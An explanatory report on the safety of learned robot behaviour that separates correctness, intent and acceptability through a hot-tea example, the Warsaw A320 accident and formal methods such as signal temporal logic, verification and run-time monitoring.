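# Safety Properties of Learned Robot Behaviour: Correctness, Intent and Acceptability as Separate Requirements

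## How robots learn behaviour and three questions to ask of it

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which engineers fit a robot's behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. They fit a policy, which is a function that takes what the robot currently senses and any instruction from a person, and returns the robot's next movement. The policy is usually a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match recorded examples or score well on some measure.

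Robots of this kind have begun to reach homes. 1X has taken orders for *NEO*, a humanoid that accepts spoken requests and runs on a learned model. For chores outside the model's range, the order page offers scheduled sessions in which a company employee supervises the robot remotely. Reliability is still modest. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, tried its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes and reported in September 2026 that they finished 56% of trials, where finishing meant completing the whole job of tidying a living room, folding towels or making a bed. A model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour finished 9% of trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). Completion rates don't measure how a robot did the job, which also matters to the people who live with it.

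### Learning from demonstrations and from rewards

A policy runs in a loop. The cameras take an image, the network returns a movement, the arm moves a little, and the cameras take another image. If someone shifts a mug while the robot is reaching for it, the next image shows the mug in its new place and the network's output changes. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) therefore describes learned behaviour as a mapping from situations to actions, not a recording of one sequence of movements.

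A trajectory is the full record of everything the robot and its surroundings did during one attempt at a task. Researchers usually store much less. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes training data in which a trajectory consists of camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, and the commands that moved them. If a person flinches outside the camera's view, the flinch is part of what happened, but such data doesn't record it.

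Most training starts from demonstrations. A demonstration is a recorded example of a task being done, and the usual way to make one is for a person to steer the robot through the job by remote control. Engineers then train the policy to imitate the recordings, a method called behavioural cloning, which *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as "copying" the expert. In the notation of Ai and colleagues, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that achieve

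$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recordings, $o_{t-T:t}$ is what the robot sensed over the last few moments, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the movement that followed in the recording, and $C_t$ is the accompanying context, conventionally a written instruction. Training makes the policy more likely to produce the recorded movements in the recorded circumstances. When the context holds only an instruction, the policy is scored only on how closely it resembles the demonstrators.

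The policy gives probabilities because, as Quartey points out, the average of several valid approaches need not be valid itself. If one demonstrator carries a mug round the left side of a chair and another carries it round the right, a network that learned the average of the two would steer the robot into the chair. Many recent policies therefore model the whole range of movements that people made and draw one short stretch of movement from it. The robot carries out part of that stretch, then observes its surroundings again.

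Robots trained only by imitation tend to succeed often but also fail often. The robotics company Physical Intelligence found it fairly easy to train robots from demonstrations to succeed about half the time, but very hard to make them succeed every time. The company's *π*0.6* (2025) attributes this difficulty to compounding errors. If the gripper lands slightly off, the scene no longer quite matches anything in the recordings, and the next error is likely to be larger. Unlike a language model's bad sentence, a robot's mistake, such as nudging a cup, changes the physical world in which it must act next.

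The other main way to train a policy uses a reward, a number that scores what happened. In reinforcement learning, the robot or a simulation of it makes many attempts, and training makes the actions that led to higher total reward more likely. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) distinguishes the two methods by what people supply, which is expert examples for imitation and a reward function for reinforcement learning. The simplest reward is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Engineers can also write denser rewards that give partial credit for each stage, or fit a reward function to demonstrations and train on that. All of these rewards reflect only what went into them. In Bharadhwaj's example, a robot is rewarded for setting a cup of water down in the right spot, and it gets the same reward if it spills water on a laptop along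 the way.

When a reward arrives only at the end, it is also unclear which of several hundred movements led to it. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) into an espresso machine because of a mistake it made earlier, when grasping it. The company therefore trains a second network, a value function, to predict from the current situation how many steps remain until the task is complete. An action was probably good if the prediction improves after it, and probably bad if the prediction worsens. The engineers label every action in the data this way, train the policy on all of them with the label as an extra input, and set the label to "good" when the robot is working.

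In practice, laboratories mix the methods. The company trained this model first with reinforcement learning on existing data, then with demonstrations of each task, and then by letting the robot practise. During practice, a person took over to correct large mistakes, and rewards shaped the rest of the learning. Practice more than doubled the number of espressos the robot completed per hour, and success rates on most of the tasks passed 90%. One robot made coffee from 5:30 a.m. until 11:30 p.m.

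### Vision-language-action models

A policy trained on a single chore can perform only that chore. To build a robot that can follow different requests, engineers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on large collections of images and text that can, for instance, answer a question about a photograph. They then train it further on robot trajectories, each labelled with a command. The resulting vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements.

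*When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes what happens at each step. The model converts the current images and the words of the instruction into tokens, small units that the network can process together. A Transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, combines them and produces a list of numbers, such as joint velocities or a command to the gripper. The *π0.7* model of Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence has about five billion parameters, with roughly four billion in the vision-language part and 860 million in an "action expert" that turns the model's internal signals into a short run of movements. The company has since opened its latest models to outside developers in a trial that began in October 2026.

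A VLA model takes both the instruction and the picture as inputs, and each makes some movements more probable and others less. No part of this process checks whether the finished movement matches the instruction. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) observes that in many VLA models language serves mainly to set the goal. The way the robot reaches that goal comes mostly from the demonstrations.

Ai and colleagues try to let the prompt specify how a robot should do a task. They point out that a command like "open the fridge door" leaves out how the hand should take hold of the handle. They therefore label their training data with how long each attempt took, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given segment. The data also includes pictures of what the scene should look like a moment later. An operator can then ask for a task at high speed, at quality 5, without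 mistakes. However, the operator can specify only the aspects of manner that somebody thought to label, and a quality score of 5 means whatever the scorers took quality to be.

A robot can also follow hand-written rules. Quartey compares the two approaches on one household request, to bring the red book on the table to the sofa. A programmer defines conditions that are either true or false, such as whether the robot is holding the book, and writes down for each action what must be true beforehand and what becomes true afterwards. Picking up the book requires a free gripper and a book within reach; afterwards the robot is holding the book and the book is no longer on the table. A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that ends with the book on the sofa, and the programmer can add a constraint that the robot stay out of some part of the room. A person can read the rules to see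 why the robot went to the table first. In a VLA model the same regularity, if training produced it at all, is spread over billions of parameters, so there is no line to read or correct. Written rules can still be wrong, because a plan may satisfy a specification that misstates what the person asked for. The two approaches can be combined by having a planner use learned policies for individual skills such as grasping.

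### Hot tea, a phone call and a visitor

Suppose a home robot runs a VLA model. Its owner is in the living room on a phone call, and a visitor sits nearby. The owner covers the phone for a second and says "bring me my tea". A full mug, still very hot, stands on the kitchen counter. The manufacturer has written down what any carrying job must satisfy: the mug tilts by less than 15 degrees throughout, and it ends up on the table next to the person who asked. (The example runs a little ahead of at least one product. NEO cannot pick up hot things, its maker's chief executive says in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.)

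One question is whether the robot satisfies its written specification. An engineer can answer it from a record of the mug's angle and final position, without knowing anything about the people in the room.

Does the robot do what its owner meant? Her four-word request meant roughly that the tea should arrive while it is hot, within reach of her free hand, and without interrupting the call. If the robot leaves the mug at the far edge of the table and loudly announces that tea is served, it has met both of the manufacturer's conditions, but she has good reason to be annoyed.

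Is the robot's behaviour acceptable to the people it affects? Suppose the robot takes the shortest route, carrying the steaming mug perfectly level over the visitor's lap and setting it down silently by the owner's hand. This meets the specification and gives the owner exactly what she wanted, but the visitor, who asked for nothing, had no say in whether scalding liquid passed over them.

An attempt can also violate the specification without giving either person reason to complain. If the visitor stretches out a leg and the robot swerves, the mug may briefly tilt to 17 degrees, exceeding the specified limit, without spilling.

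Each question corresponds to a requirement, a condition that people need to be true in the world. Correctness is the requirement that the behaviour satisfies the specification, an explicit description of what the robot must and must not do, precise enough to check a trajectory against. Intent is the requirement that the behaviour matches what the user meant by a request, including the manner and limits left unsaid. Acceptability is the requirement that the behaviour may reasonably be imposed on the people it affects, including bystanders like the visitor, who are not the ones instructing the robot.

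Some robot software already records such verdicts separately. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table. The placement succeeds physically, but the person working there says "Not there", because the household keeps drinks away from laptops and nobody had told the robot. The system records separately whether the movement worked, whether the chosen action was acceptable and whether the whole task succeeded, each as true, false or unknown. If a dropped glass and a forbidden spot were both recorded as "failure", a program learning the household's rules from that record would learn false ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the system only in simulation, with computer-generated household rules and feedback. Their "acceptable" also covers any unstated local rule, whereas this report classes an unstated wish of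 the person the robot is serving, as in the laptop case, under intent.

The following chapters use "safety property" broadly, to mean any of the three requirements. In formal methods, the mathematical study of whether systems meet their specifications, the term means only a condition that some bad event never happens. Robotics has been moving toward a broader sense of safety, which traditionally meant avoiding collisions, falls and excessive force. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue that safety for robots that take open-ended requests must also cover context and what the user intends. For example, someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects, without saying so, that it will not mix bleach with ammonia.

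The division into correctness, intent and acceptability is an analytical tool, not a fixed standard in robotics, and other authors draw the lines elsewhere. Sinha and colleagues, for instance, distinguish between hazards of context, misalignment and malicious actors. The division is useful for learned behaviour because each question calls for different evidence. Whether the mug stayed level can be checked in a log file. Judging whether the owner wanted the announcement requires knowledge of her, but that knowledge is not enough to decide what the visitor should have to put up with.

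## How hand-written software connects a need to its code

The manufacturer limits the mug's tilt to 15 degrees to keep hot tea from scalding anyone. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that turns a need like this into an instruction a machine can carry out. The computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed its best-known account in the 1990s for hand-written programs. Zave recalls that basic questions puzzled them, such as what it means to refine a requirement, and that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood these better.

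### Requirement, specification and domain knowledge

Jackson and Zave separate the machine, meaning a computer with its program, from the environment, meaning the part of the world the machine is meant to improve. For a lift, the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the doors and the passengers. A few events and states belong to both the machine and the environment, such as the motor switching on or a floor sensor detecting the car. Jackson (1997) calls these "shared phenomena" in *The meaning of requirements*, and the program can affect the rest of the world only through them.

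The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes these definitions from a 1997 article by the pair. A requirement expresses what the customer desires of the environment. Domain knowledge describes the environment as it is, with or without the machine. A specification also expresses a desire, but one that a programmer can implement directly, so it refers only to shared phenomena.

In Jackson's lift example, the customer wants the car to stop at the right floor, but the program can only switch the motor and read the sensors. Two facts about the equipment connect the program's actions to where the car stops: the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will bring the car to rest a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear let the car travel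 12 inches instead of 8, the same program would still meet its specification, but passengers would face a step of nearly four inches.

The general relationship is

$$W, S \vdash R.$$

$W$ is the domain knowledge (W for "world"), $S$ is the specification and $R$ is the requirement. The symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ follows logically from what is to the left of the symbol. Jackson writes $E$, for environment, instead of $W$, and *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) uses $D$, for domain knowledge.

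Jackson insists that this is entailment, not the weaker statement "if $W$ and $S$, then $R$". The weaker statement could be true because of a fact about lifts that nobody wrote down. Entailment requires every fact the argument uses to appear in $W$, where a colleague can read it and object.

For the tea, take $R$ to be that no hot tea lands on anyone and $S$ to be that the mug tilts by less than 15 degrees. $S$ alone does not entail $R$, because a tilt that is harmless for a half-empty mug will spill a brimming one. In a mug 8 cm across, a steady tilt of 15 degrees raises the tea on the lower side by $4 \tan 15^\circ$, or about 1.1 cm. So $W$ has to include the assumption that whoever pours leaves at least that much room below the rim. If she leaves only half a centimetre, the tea spills at a little over 7 degrees, and the log will show a robot well within its limit. (A fuller $W$ would also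 need assumptions about sloshing, and about the mug not slipping in the gripper.)

Some requirements cannot be met by any program. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell which passenger pressed which button, so the customer needs different equipment rather than better software. A robot's makers face a similar problem if they want it to take extra care with hot drinks but it cannot measure temperature. They must add a sensor or find a fact that links heat to something the robot can detect, such as visible steam.

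### Verification and validation

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, uses this scheme to separate verification from validation, which are easy to confuse. Verification checks that a solution solves the problem as stated, while validation checks that the stated problem matches the real one. He divides each into two checks, which are applied to the mug below.

| Activity | What engineers check | For the mug |
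|---|---|---|
| Verification | The program satisfies the specification | Tilt stays below 15 degrees in the log |
| Verification | Specification and domain knowledge together entail the requirement | A tilt below 15 degrees keeps the tea in, given enough room below the rim |
| Validation | The engineers have found all the relevant requirements | Somebody has thought about the visitor |
| Validation | The engineers have understood the relevant facts about the world | People really do leave that much room when they pour |

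Engineers often use "verification" for the comparison of program and specification alone. For a learned robot, that means checking its trajectories against the specification.

Easterbrook regards checking a program against a precise specification as entirely objective, and so open to automation. He considers validation always subjective, because two people may disagree about the world or about what is needed. The second claim seems a little too strong for disagreements about the world, since measuring a few hundred mugs would settle how full people fill them. But measurement alone won't settle whether the visitor's unease should count as a requirement.

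Formal methods can prove that a design matches its specification, but Harper points out in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* that the proof starts from an assumption about what behaviour is required. If that assumption is wrong, a design that matches the specification will behave wrongly too.

### Reverse thrust on a wet runway

The standard teaching example, which Easterbrook takes from Jackson, is reverse thrust on aircraft. After landing, a jet can redirect part of its engines' thrust forwards to slow down. Doing this in flight is extremely dangerous, so the requirement is that reverse thrust should be available when the aircraft is moving on the runway and at no other time.

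No sensor detects "moving on the runway" directly. The example's designers use sensors that emit pulses when the wheels turn, and specify that the software enables reverse thrust if and only if there are pulses. The argument that this meets the requirement is a chain:

$$\text{reverse enabled} \Leftrightarrow \text{wheel pulses} \Leftrightarrow \text{wheels turning} \Leftrightarrow \text{moving on runway}$$

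The specification $S$ supplies the link on the left, and domain knowledge $W$ supplies the other two. Together, the three links imply the requirement $R$, so $W, S \vdash R$ holds.

If the runway is flooded, the tyres can aquaplane, riding on a film of water so that the wheels hardly turn. The aircraft is then moving along the runway, but there are no pulses, so the software keeps reverse thrust locked, exactly as specified. The argument is still valid, but its premise that wheels turn whenever an aircraft moves along a runway is false. Testing the software against its specification would not reveal this.

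Adding sensors helps, but each new rule brings its own assumptions. Rob Ashmore of the UK's defence research laboratory works through an example in the University of York's *The importance of intent*. Designers might fit a switch to each of the two main landing-gear legs and treat the aircraft as on the ground when both switches register weight. Because one damaged switch would defeat this rule, they might also accept a single switch if the wheel on that leg is turning fast enough. But in a crosswind a pilot may land with one wing low, which puts weight on only one leg, and on a wet runway that leg's wheel may not turn. Neither version of the rule would then detect that the aircraft is on the ground.

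### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

Something close to this happened to Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 arriving in Warsaw from Frankfurt. According to the official accident report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, and were flying about 20 knots faster than normal. The tailwind was also well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit. They landed with the right wing low to counter the crosswind, and the right main wheels touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Four seconds later the reverse thrust levers were at full, but nothing happened. The pilot also tried the wheel brakes, and when they didn't work he asked his colleague for help.

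The left leg registered contact nine seconds after the right, 1,525 metres along the runway. Until then, the aircraft's systems had blocked reverse thrust and the ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after that contact. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h), hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died.

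The textbooks simplify the mechanism. According to the official report, reverse thrust required the shock absorbers in both main legs to be compressed, regardless of wheel speed. The spoilers required either both shock absorbers to be compressed or both sets of main wheels to be turning at more than 72 knots. The false assumption behind the reverse-thrust rule was therefore that an aircraft on the runway has its weight on both main legs. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, describes a looser rule in which one leg plus a spinning wheel would have been enough, and says that aquaplaning also helped to keep the system locked. The official report is the better authority on the rule.

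Leyman's estimates explain why the assumption failed. At 149 knots the wings were still carrying about 49.5 tonnes of an aircraft weighing just under 59, which left some 9 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing a single shock absorber took 6.3 tonnes, so there wasn't enough weight to compress two. Even a level landing at that speed would have delayed the braking by about four seconds. The sensors measured weight as a stand-in for contact with the ground, but at high speed an aircraft can be on the ground with little weight on its wheels.

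The software alone did not cause the accident. The investigators put the crew's decisions first and listed the braking design as something that affected the crew's actions. Leyman calculates that with a different braking rule, and everything else unchanged, the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 metres, just inside the runway. If the crew had kept to the airline's limits on approach speed and tailwind, it would have stopped after 2,225 metres. He thinks it pointless to pick out one cause. Still, the investigators found the aircraft serviceable, and the braking logic operated as designed while preventing the crew from braking when they needed to, with no way to override it.

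### What engineers can do with a written rule

The official report's condition for reverse thrust fits on one line. In made-up code (not Airbus's own), it might read:

```
reverse_allowed = left_leg_compressed and right_leg_compressed
```

Engineers can trace this line to the requirement it serves, that reverse thrust be available only on the ground, and to the assumption that connects the two. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, recommends recording such links so that engineers can find which parts of the specification have to change if an assumption turns out to be false. Reviewers can also use the record to look for problems in advance, which van Lamsweerde does by negating each doubtful assumption and looking for circumstances that would make the negation true. For "an aircraft on the runway has weight on both legs", one such circumstance is a crosswind landing, in which one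 leg can touch down before the other.

The word "and" in that line also makes a debatable choice visible. Requiring both legs makes it harder for one faulty switch to release reverse thrust in the air, but easier for a tilted landing to keep reverse thrust locked on the ground. A reviewer who thinks the balance is wrong knows which word to change and which tests to repeat.

When $W, S \vdash R$ fails, Godfrey and colleagues list three possible repairs: strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain knowledge, or weaken the requirement. Their example is a level crossing where the gate starts to close when a train is 200 metres away. If the gate takes 10 seconds to close, it is down in time only for trains travelling below 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The railway can start closing the gate earlier, impose a speed limit so that trains can be assumed to travel slowly enough, or accept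 less protection.

The aftermath of Warsaw fits this list fairly well. One option was to change the rule, and Leyman notes that the larger A330 and A340 accepted one main leg plus the nose wheel. He had also heard informally that Lufthansa advised its pilots to use less than full flap in extreme weather, and that Airbus added logic to reduce lift at touchdown. Both of these measures keep the old rule and make its assumption more likely to hold.

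This account makes hand-written software look somewhat better than it is. Godfrey and colleagues concede that a program the size of an operating system is too large for anyone to understand all its code, so engineers describe its behaviour in probabilities instead. Linking lines of code to requirements also doesn't help with a requirement that nobody thought of. Still, when a rule in hand-written software is wrong, it is written somewhere in the code and engineers can look for it, unlike in a trained network. Godfrey and colleagues add that for learned systems $S$ itself becomes informal, as $W$ and $R$ always were.

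### Correct code and mistaken intentions

Another of van Lamsweerde's examples is closer to the robot with the tea, because the machine has to infer what a person wants. A car maker wants the handbrake to release itself when the driver wants to set off. No sensor detects that wish, but a driver who wants to set off presses the accelerator, which raises the engine speed, and the controller can measure engine speed. The designers therefore specify that the handbrake releases when the engine speed rises.

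A car's software releases the handbrake when the engine speed rises, because its designers treated that rise as equivalent to the driver's intent to move off. On a hot day, the air conditioning starts and also raises the engine speed, so the handbrake releases when nobody meant to move the car. The program meets its specification, and none of it was learned from data. The designers could make it ignore engine speed changes caused by the air conditioning, or fit a button for the driver to release the handbrake.

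The gap between correctness and intent did not begin with robot learning. In 1997, Jackson distinguished failures of this kind from programming errors. He wrote that software can satisfy its specification and still produce results that nobody intended, some of them disastrous.

### The semantic gap

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call this distance the semantic gap. It is the difference between the functions people intend a system to have, many of which they leave implicit, and the functions its explicit specification describes. Burton and colleagues regard matching a specification to people's intentions as already a problem for any complex system, and one that autonomy makes much harder for three reasons.

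The surroundings are too varied and changeable to describe in full. Their example is city traffic, where road users differ in size, speed and ability, and may change their habits once driverless cars arrive. Homes have fewer moving objects but perhaps less order, because no traffic rules govern how people move around them.

The system is complex and hard to predict. It may adapt after release, and it recognises its surroundings imperfectly. Burton and colleagues describe a classifier that gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian, then gives 26% for a person and 67% for a road sign in the next frame, which looks the same to a human. A rule such as "keep away from pedestrians" can be no more reliable than the component that identifies pedestrians. In their view, learning such things from data instead of writing them down only moves the difficulty to showing that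 the learned behaviour matches the intent.

Their remaining cause is the transfer of decisions from people to the machine, which probably matters most in the tea example. Someone carrying a hot drink across a room uses their own judgement to walk round a guest, so nobody has to write that instruction down. When a robot carries the drink, the judgement has to come from somewhere else, and a specification that lists what the old equipment did will leave it out.

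Designers can shrink the gap by requiring less of the system. Burton and colleagues mention cars that drive themselves only on certain stretches of highway, in limited weather, without overtaking. A tea robot that worked only in empty rooms would need a much shorter specification, but it would be of little use for serving visitors.

### Malfunction and insufficient specification

Car makers have built a related distinction into their standards. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, as Burton and colleagues point out. Examples include a broken sensor and a program that departs from its specification. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that remain when nothing malfunctions. Some come from a specification that fails to provide for a situation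 the vehicle meets. Others come from performance limits, such as a camera that cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. When Burton and colleagues wrote, the SOTIF work still concentrated on driver assistance; the full standard, published in 2022, extends to higher levels of automation.

These standards apply to road vehicles, not home robots, but the same categories can be used for both. If a motor in the robot's wrist fails and the mug drops, that is a malfunction. If the robot carries the mug level over the visitor's lap because the specification limits only tilt and final position, the specification is insufficient, and testing the wrist motor would not reveal the fault. If the specification does require a safe distance from people but the camera misses the visitor's outstretched leg, the robot has reached a performance limit. The loud announcement during the phone call falls outside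 both standards because it puts nobody at risk of injury.

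## Correctness: satisfying a written specification

A robot is correct when its behaviour satisfies its specification, even if the specification is a poor one. Researchers in formal methods make this relation exact by treating behaviour as a sequence. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour as a sequence of states that the system can produce from a possible starting state. A specification divides all conceivable sequences into permitted and forbidden ones, so *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) treats a property as a set of such sequences, or traces.

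Let $\mathcal{T}(\pi, I)$ be the set of trajectories that the policy $\pi$ can produce from any starting situation in a set $I$, and let $\Phi$ be the set of trajectories that the specification permits. The policy is correct if

$$\mathcal{T}(\pi, I) \subseteq \Phi.$$

The log of one delivery shows only that one trajectory lies in $\Phi$. The definition requires every trajectory the policy could produce, from every situation in $I$, to lie in $\Phi$, and those situations might include brimming mugs, wet floors and visitors who stand up suddenly. Many learned policies also choose their movements at random from a range, so the same start can lead to many trajectories, some very improbable. A weaker and more practical condition is that the probability of a trajectory falling outside $\Phi$ is below some small number.

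### Safety and liveness

The manufacturer's tilt limit is a safety property in the formal sense, meaning that something bad never happens. If the mug tips to 17 degrees eight seconds into the job, the robot has broken the limit, and nothing it does afterwards can undo that. The manufacturer's other condition, delivery to the table, is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. No finite delay breaks this condition, because the robot could still deliver the tea.

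In Tripakis's notation, a property $L$ is a liveness property if

$$\forall \sigma \in \Sigma^{*}\;\; \exists \rho \in \Sigma^{\omega} : \;\sigma \cdot \rho \in L.$$

Here $\sigma$ is any finite beginning, $\rho$ is an endless continuation, and $\sigma \cdot \rho$ is $\sigma$ followed by $\rho$. However badly a trajectory begins, some continuation would still satisfy the property, though the robot may not be able to carry out that continuation. Tripakis also gives a theorem from 1985 that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

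A log is always finite, so it can prove that a robot broke a safety property but not that it broke a liveness property. Engineers can avoid this problem by adding a deadline. "The tea is on the table within two minutes" is a safety property, because two minutes passing without tea on the table is a bad event that a log can record.

A robot that never moves satisfies the tilt limit, as well as limits on its speed, its joint torque and how hard it pushes against furniture. (It can still break some safety properties. If it must stay a metre away from people, it breaks that rule when someone walks up to it.) *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from driving. The safest way for a car to join a motorway is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but that isn't a reasonable way to drive on a busy road.

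Adding a liveness property doesn't always get the robot moving. Manganaris and colleagues imagine a robot whose specification requires it to keep returning to its charging station for ever. The robot can comply by parking there permanently. To prevent this, they combine the specification with a competing goal, such as a reward for collecting and tidying objects, to give the robot a reason to leave.

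### Signal temporal logic and robustness

To check a condition on measured quantities automatically, engineers need a formal language for it. Signal temporal logic (STL) starts with comparisons between a measurement and a threshold, such as "tilt is below 15 degrees". It joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and adds operators for time: $\Box_{[a,b]}$ for "always between times $a$ and $b$", $\Diamond_{[a,b]}$ for "at some moment between $a$ and $b$", and one for "until". With a two-minute deadline, the mug's specification might be

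$$\Box_{[0,120]}\,(\text{tilt} < 15^\circ)\;\wedge\;\Diamond_{[0,120]}\,(\text{distance} < 10\ \text{cm}),$$

where the distance is from the mug to a spot on the table beside the owner. Putting the condition this precisely exposes a mistake. The robot could carry the mug past the right spot and take it back to the kitchen, and the formula would still be true. To require that the mug stay there, the engineer has to put an "always" inside the "eventually".

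STL gives more than a verdict of true or false. Its robustness, usually written $\rho$, is the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates the formula. For a limit from above, the margin at each moment is the limit minus the measurement. Suppose the robot logs four moments:

| Moment | Tilt | Margin (15° − tilt) | Distance | Margin (10 cm − distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4° | 11 | 300 cm | −290 |
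| 2 | 9° | 6 | 180 cm | −170 |
| 3 | 17° | −2 | 60 cm | −50 |
| 4 | 11° | 4 | 4 cm | 6 |

"Always" takes the smallest margin, so the robustness of the tilt condition is $\min(11, 6, -2, 4) = -2$, which means the robot exceeded the limit by two degrees at its worst moment. "Eventually" takes the largest margin, which for the distance is 6. "And" takes the smaller of the two values, so the robustness of the whole formula is $\min(-2, 6) = -2$, and the robot violated its specification even though the tea arrived.

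The margin helps to separate a narrow pass from a comfortable one, since deliveries that peak at 14.9 degrees and 4 degrees both comply. But the last step compared degrees with centimetres, so the result depends on the choice of units unless someone puts the two on a common scale. The worst margin also ignores duration, so a tilt of 17 degrees for a twentieth of a second scores the same as a whole journey at 17 degrees. A spike between two logged moments doesn't count.

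### Synthesis

Kress-Gazit and colleagues group the methods for gaining confidence in a system into four kinds, from most to least exhaustive: synthesis, formal verification, run-time monitoring and testing. The less exhaustive methods can handle more complex systems in more realistic settings.

In synthesis, software generates the controller from the specification, so the result is correct by construction. Engineers can't produce a network with billions of parameters this way, but they can turn the specification into a training signal, for instance by rewarding a policy for higher STL robustness. This makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so somebody still has to check the trained policy.

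A recent alternative is to generate the rules instead of the policy. *LEAP* (Fan, Hu et al., 2026) uses a language model to write the conditions that any valid motion must meet, covering the goal, the physics and the robot's limits. The model writes them in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. A solver then searches for a motion, and before the arm moves, a verifier checks that motion for every value consistent with the camera images. For an empty glass cup, the conditions allow grasps at the rim, the handle or the side. When the cup contains water, its estimated mass doubles and the conditions allow only the side grasp. On three tabletop tasks with a real arm, the system succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts, compared with 5 of 15 when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled the arm directly.

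A certificate from LEAP covers only the stated conditions. It does not establish that the true scene lies within the camera's estimates, that the arm follows its commands accurately, or that the conditions hold between the checked points. A language model writes the conditions and may leave out one that matters. Without a limit on tilt, for example, the verifier will pass a motion that spills the water.

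### Formal verification

Formal verification begins with a finished design and tries either to prove that it always meets the specification or to find a counterexample. For a neural network $\mathcal{N}$, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, put the question as whether

$$\exists x : \mathcal{P}(x) \wedge \mathcal{Q}(\mathcal{N}(x)).$$

$\mathcal{P}$ describes the inputs of interest, such as an obstacle close ahead, and $\mathcal{Q}$ describes forbidden outputs, such as driving forward. If a solver proves that no input satisfying $\mathcal{P}$ produces an output satisfying $\mathcal{Q}$, the proof covers all such inputs, including those that nobody has tested.

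Tests cannot give that kind of assurance, but obtaining it for a whole VLA model is infeasible. The problem is NP-complete, so the computation can become impractical as networks grow, and existing tools handle only fairly small ones. Manganaris and colleagues add that many of these tools assume simple network designs, and that work on Transformers is only beginning. $\mathcal{P}$ is also hard to write for camera input. "Obstacle within 30 cm" is a simple inequality on a distance sensor's reading, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show that the mug is above someone's lap.

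A proof about single outputs also does not establish correctness, which concerns whole trajectories. Reachability analysis addresses this by computing every state that the robot and its surroundings could reach from a set of starting states. If no reachable state has the mug tilted beyond 15 degrees, the tilt limit holds. The computation needs an accurate model of how everything moves, including the arm, the mug and anyone who might bump into them. It also has to overestimate the set of reachable states to avoid missing any, and the overestimate can grow until the analysis flags violations in states that could never occur. Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have mostly demonstrated the main version of this method on small simulated systems, such as quadcopters and simplified cars.

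Corsi and colleagues avoid the size problem by splitting the policy in two. A large model processes the camera images and the instruction and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network combines these numbers with readings from dedicated sensors, such as laser distance sensors, and chooses the action. The verification condition is that the small network must never choose a forbidden action in a dangerous situation, whatever numbers the large model sends, so a hallucination in the large model can't break the guarantee.

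Their software certifies large parts of the small network's input range, with a bounded chance of error, and a run-time shield replaces unsafe actions in the rest of that range. The combination had no violations in any of their simulated settings, which involved navigation but not carrying things. The guarantee covers only what the dedicated sensors measure. Laser distances could help keep the robot from walking into the visitor, but they contain no information about the tea's temperature.

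### Run-time monitoring

A monitor computes margins like those in the table while the robot works. It needs only the measurements, so the size of the policy doesn't matter. It can establish whether the current delivery has complied so far, but not whether the next one will. Some monitors also forecast the next few moments to raise an alarm before a violation.

An alarm is useful only if the robot can do something safe in response. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention shutting the robot down or switching it to a safe mode, but stopping suddenly may not be safe if the robot is holding scalding tea over somebody's legs.

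Monitors already run on real one-armed and two-armed robots, but most of the examples Manganaris and colleagues describe work without an explicit specification. These monitors detect situations unlike the training data, or use a vision-language model to assess whether the task seems to be going well. Such checks can detect that a robot is struggling, but they don't establish correctness, because there is no written condition for the behaviour to satisfy.

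### Testing and the meaning of 200 clean trials

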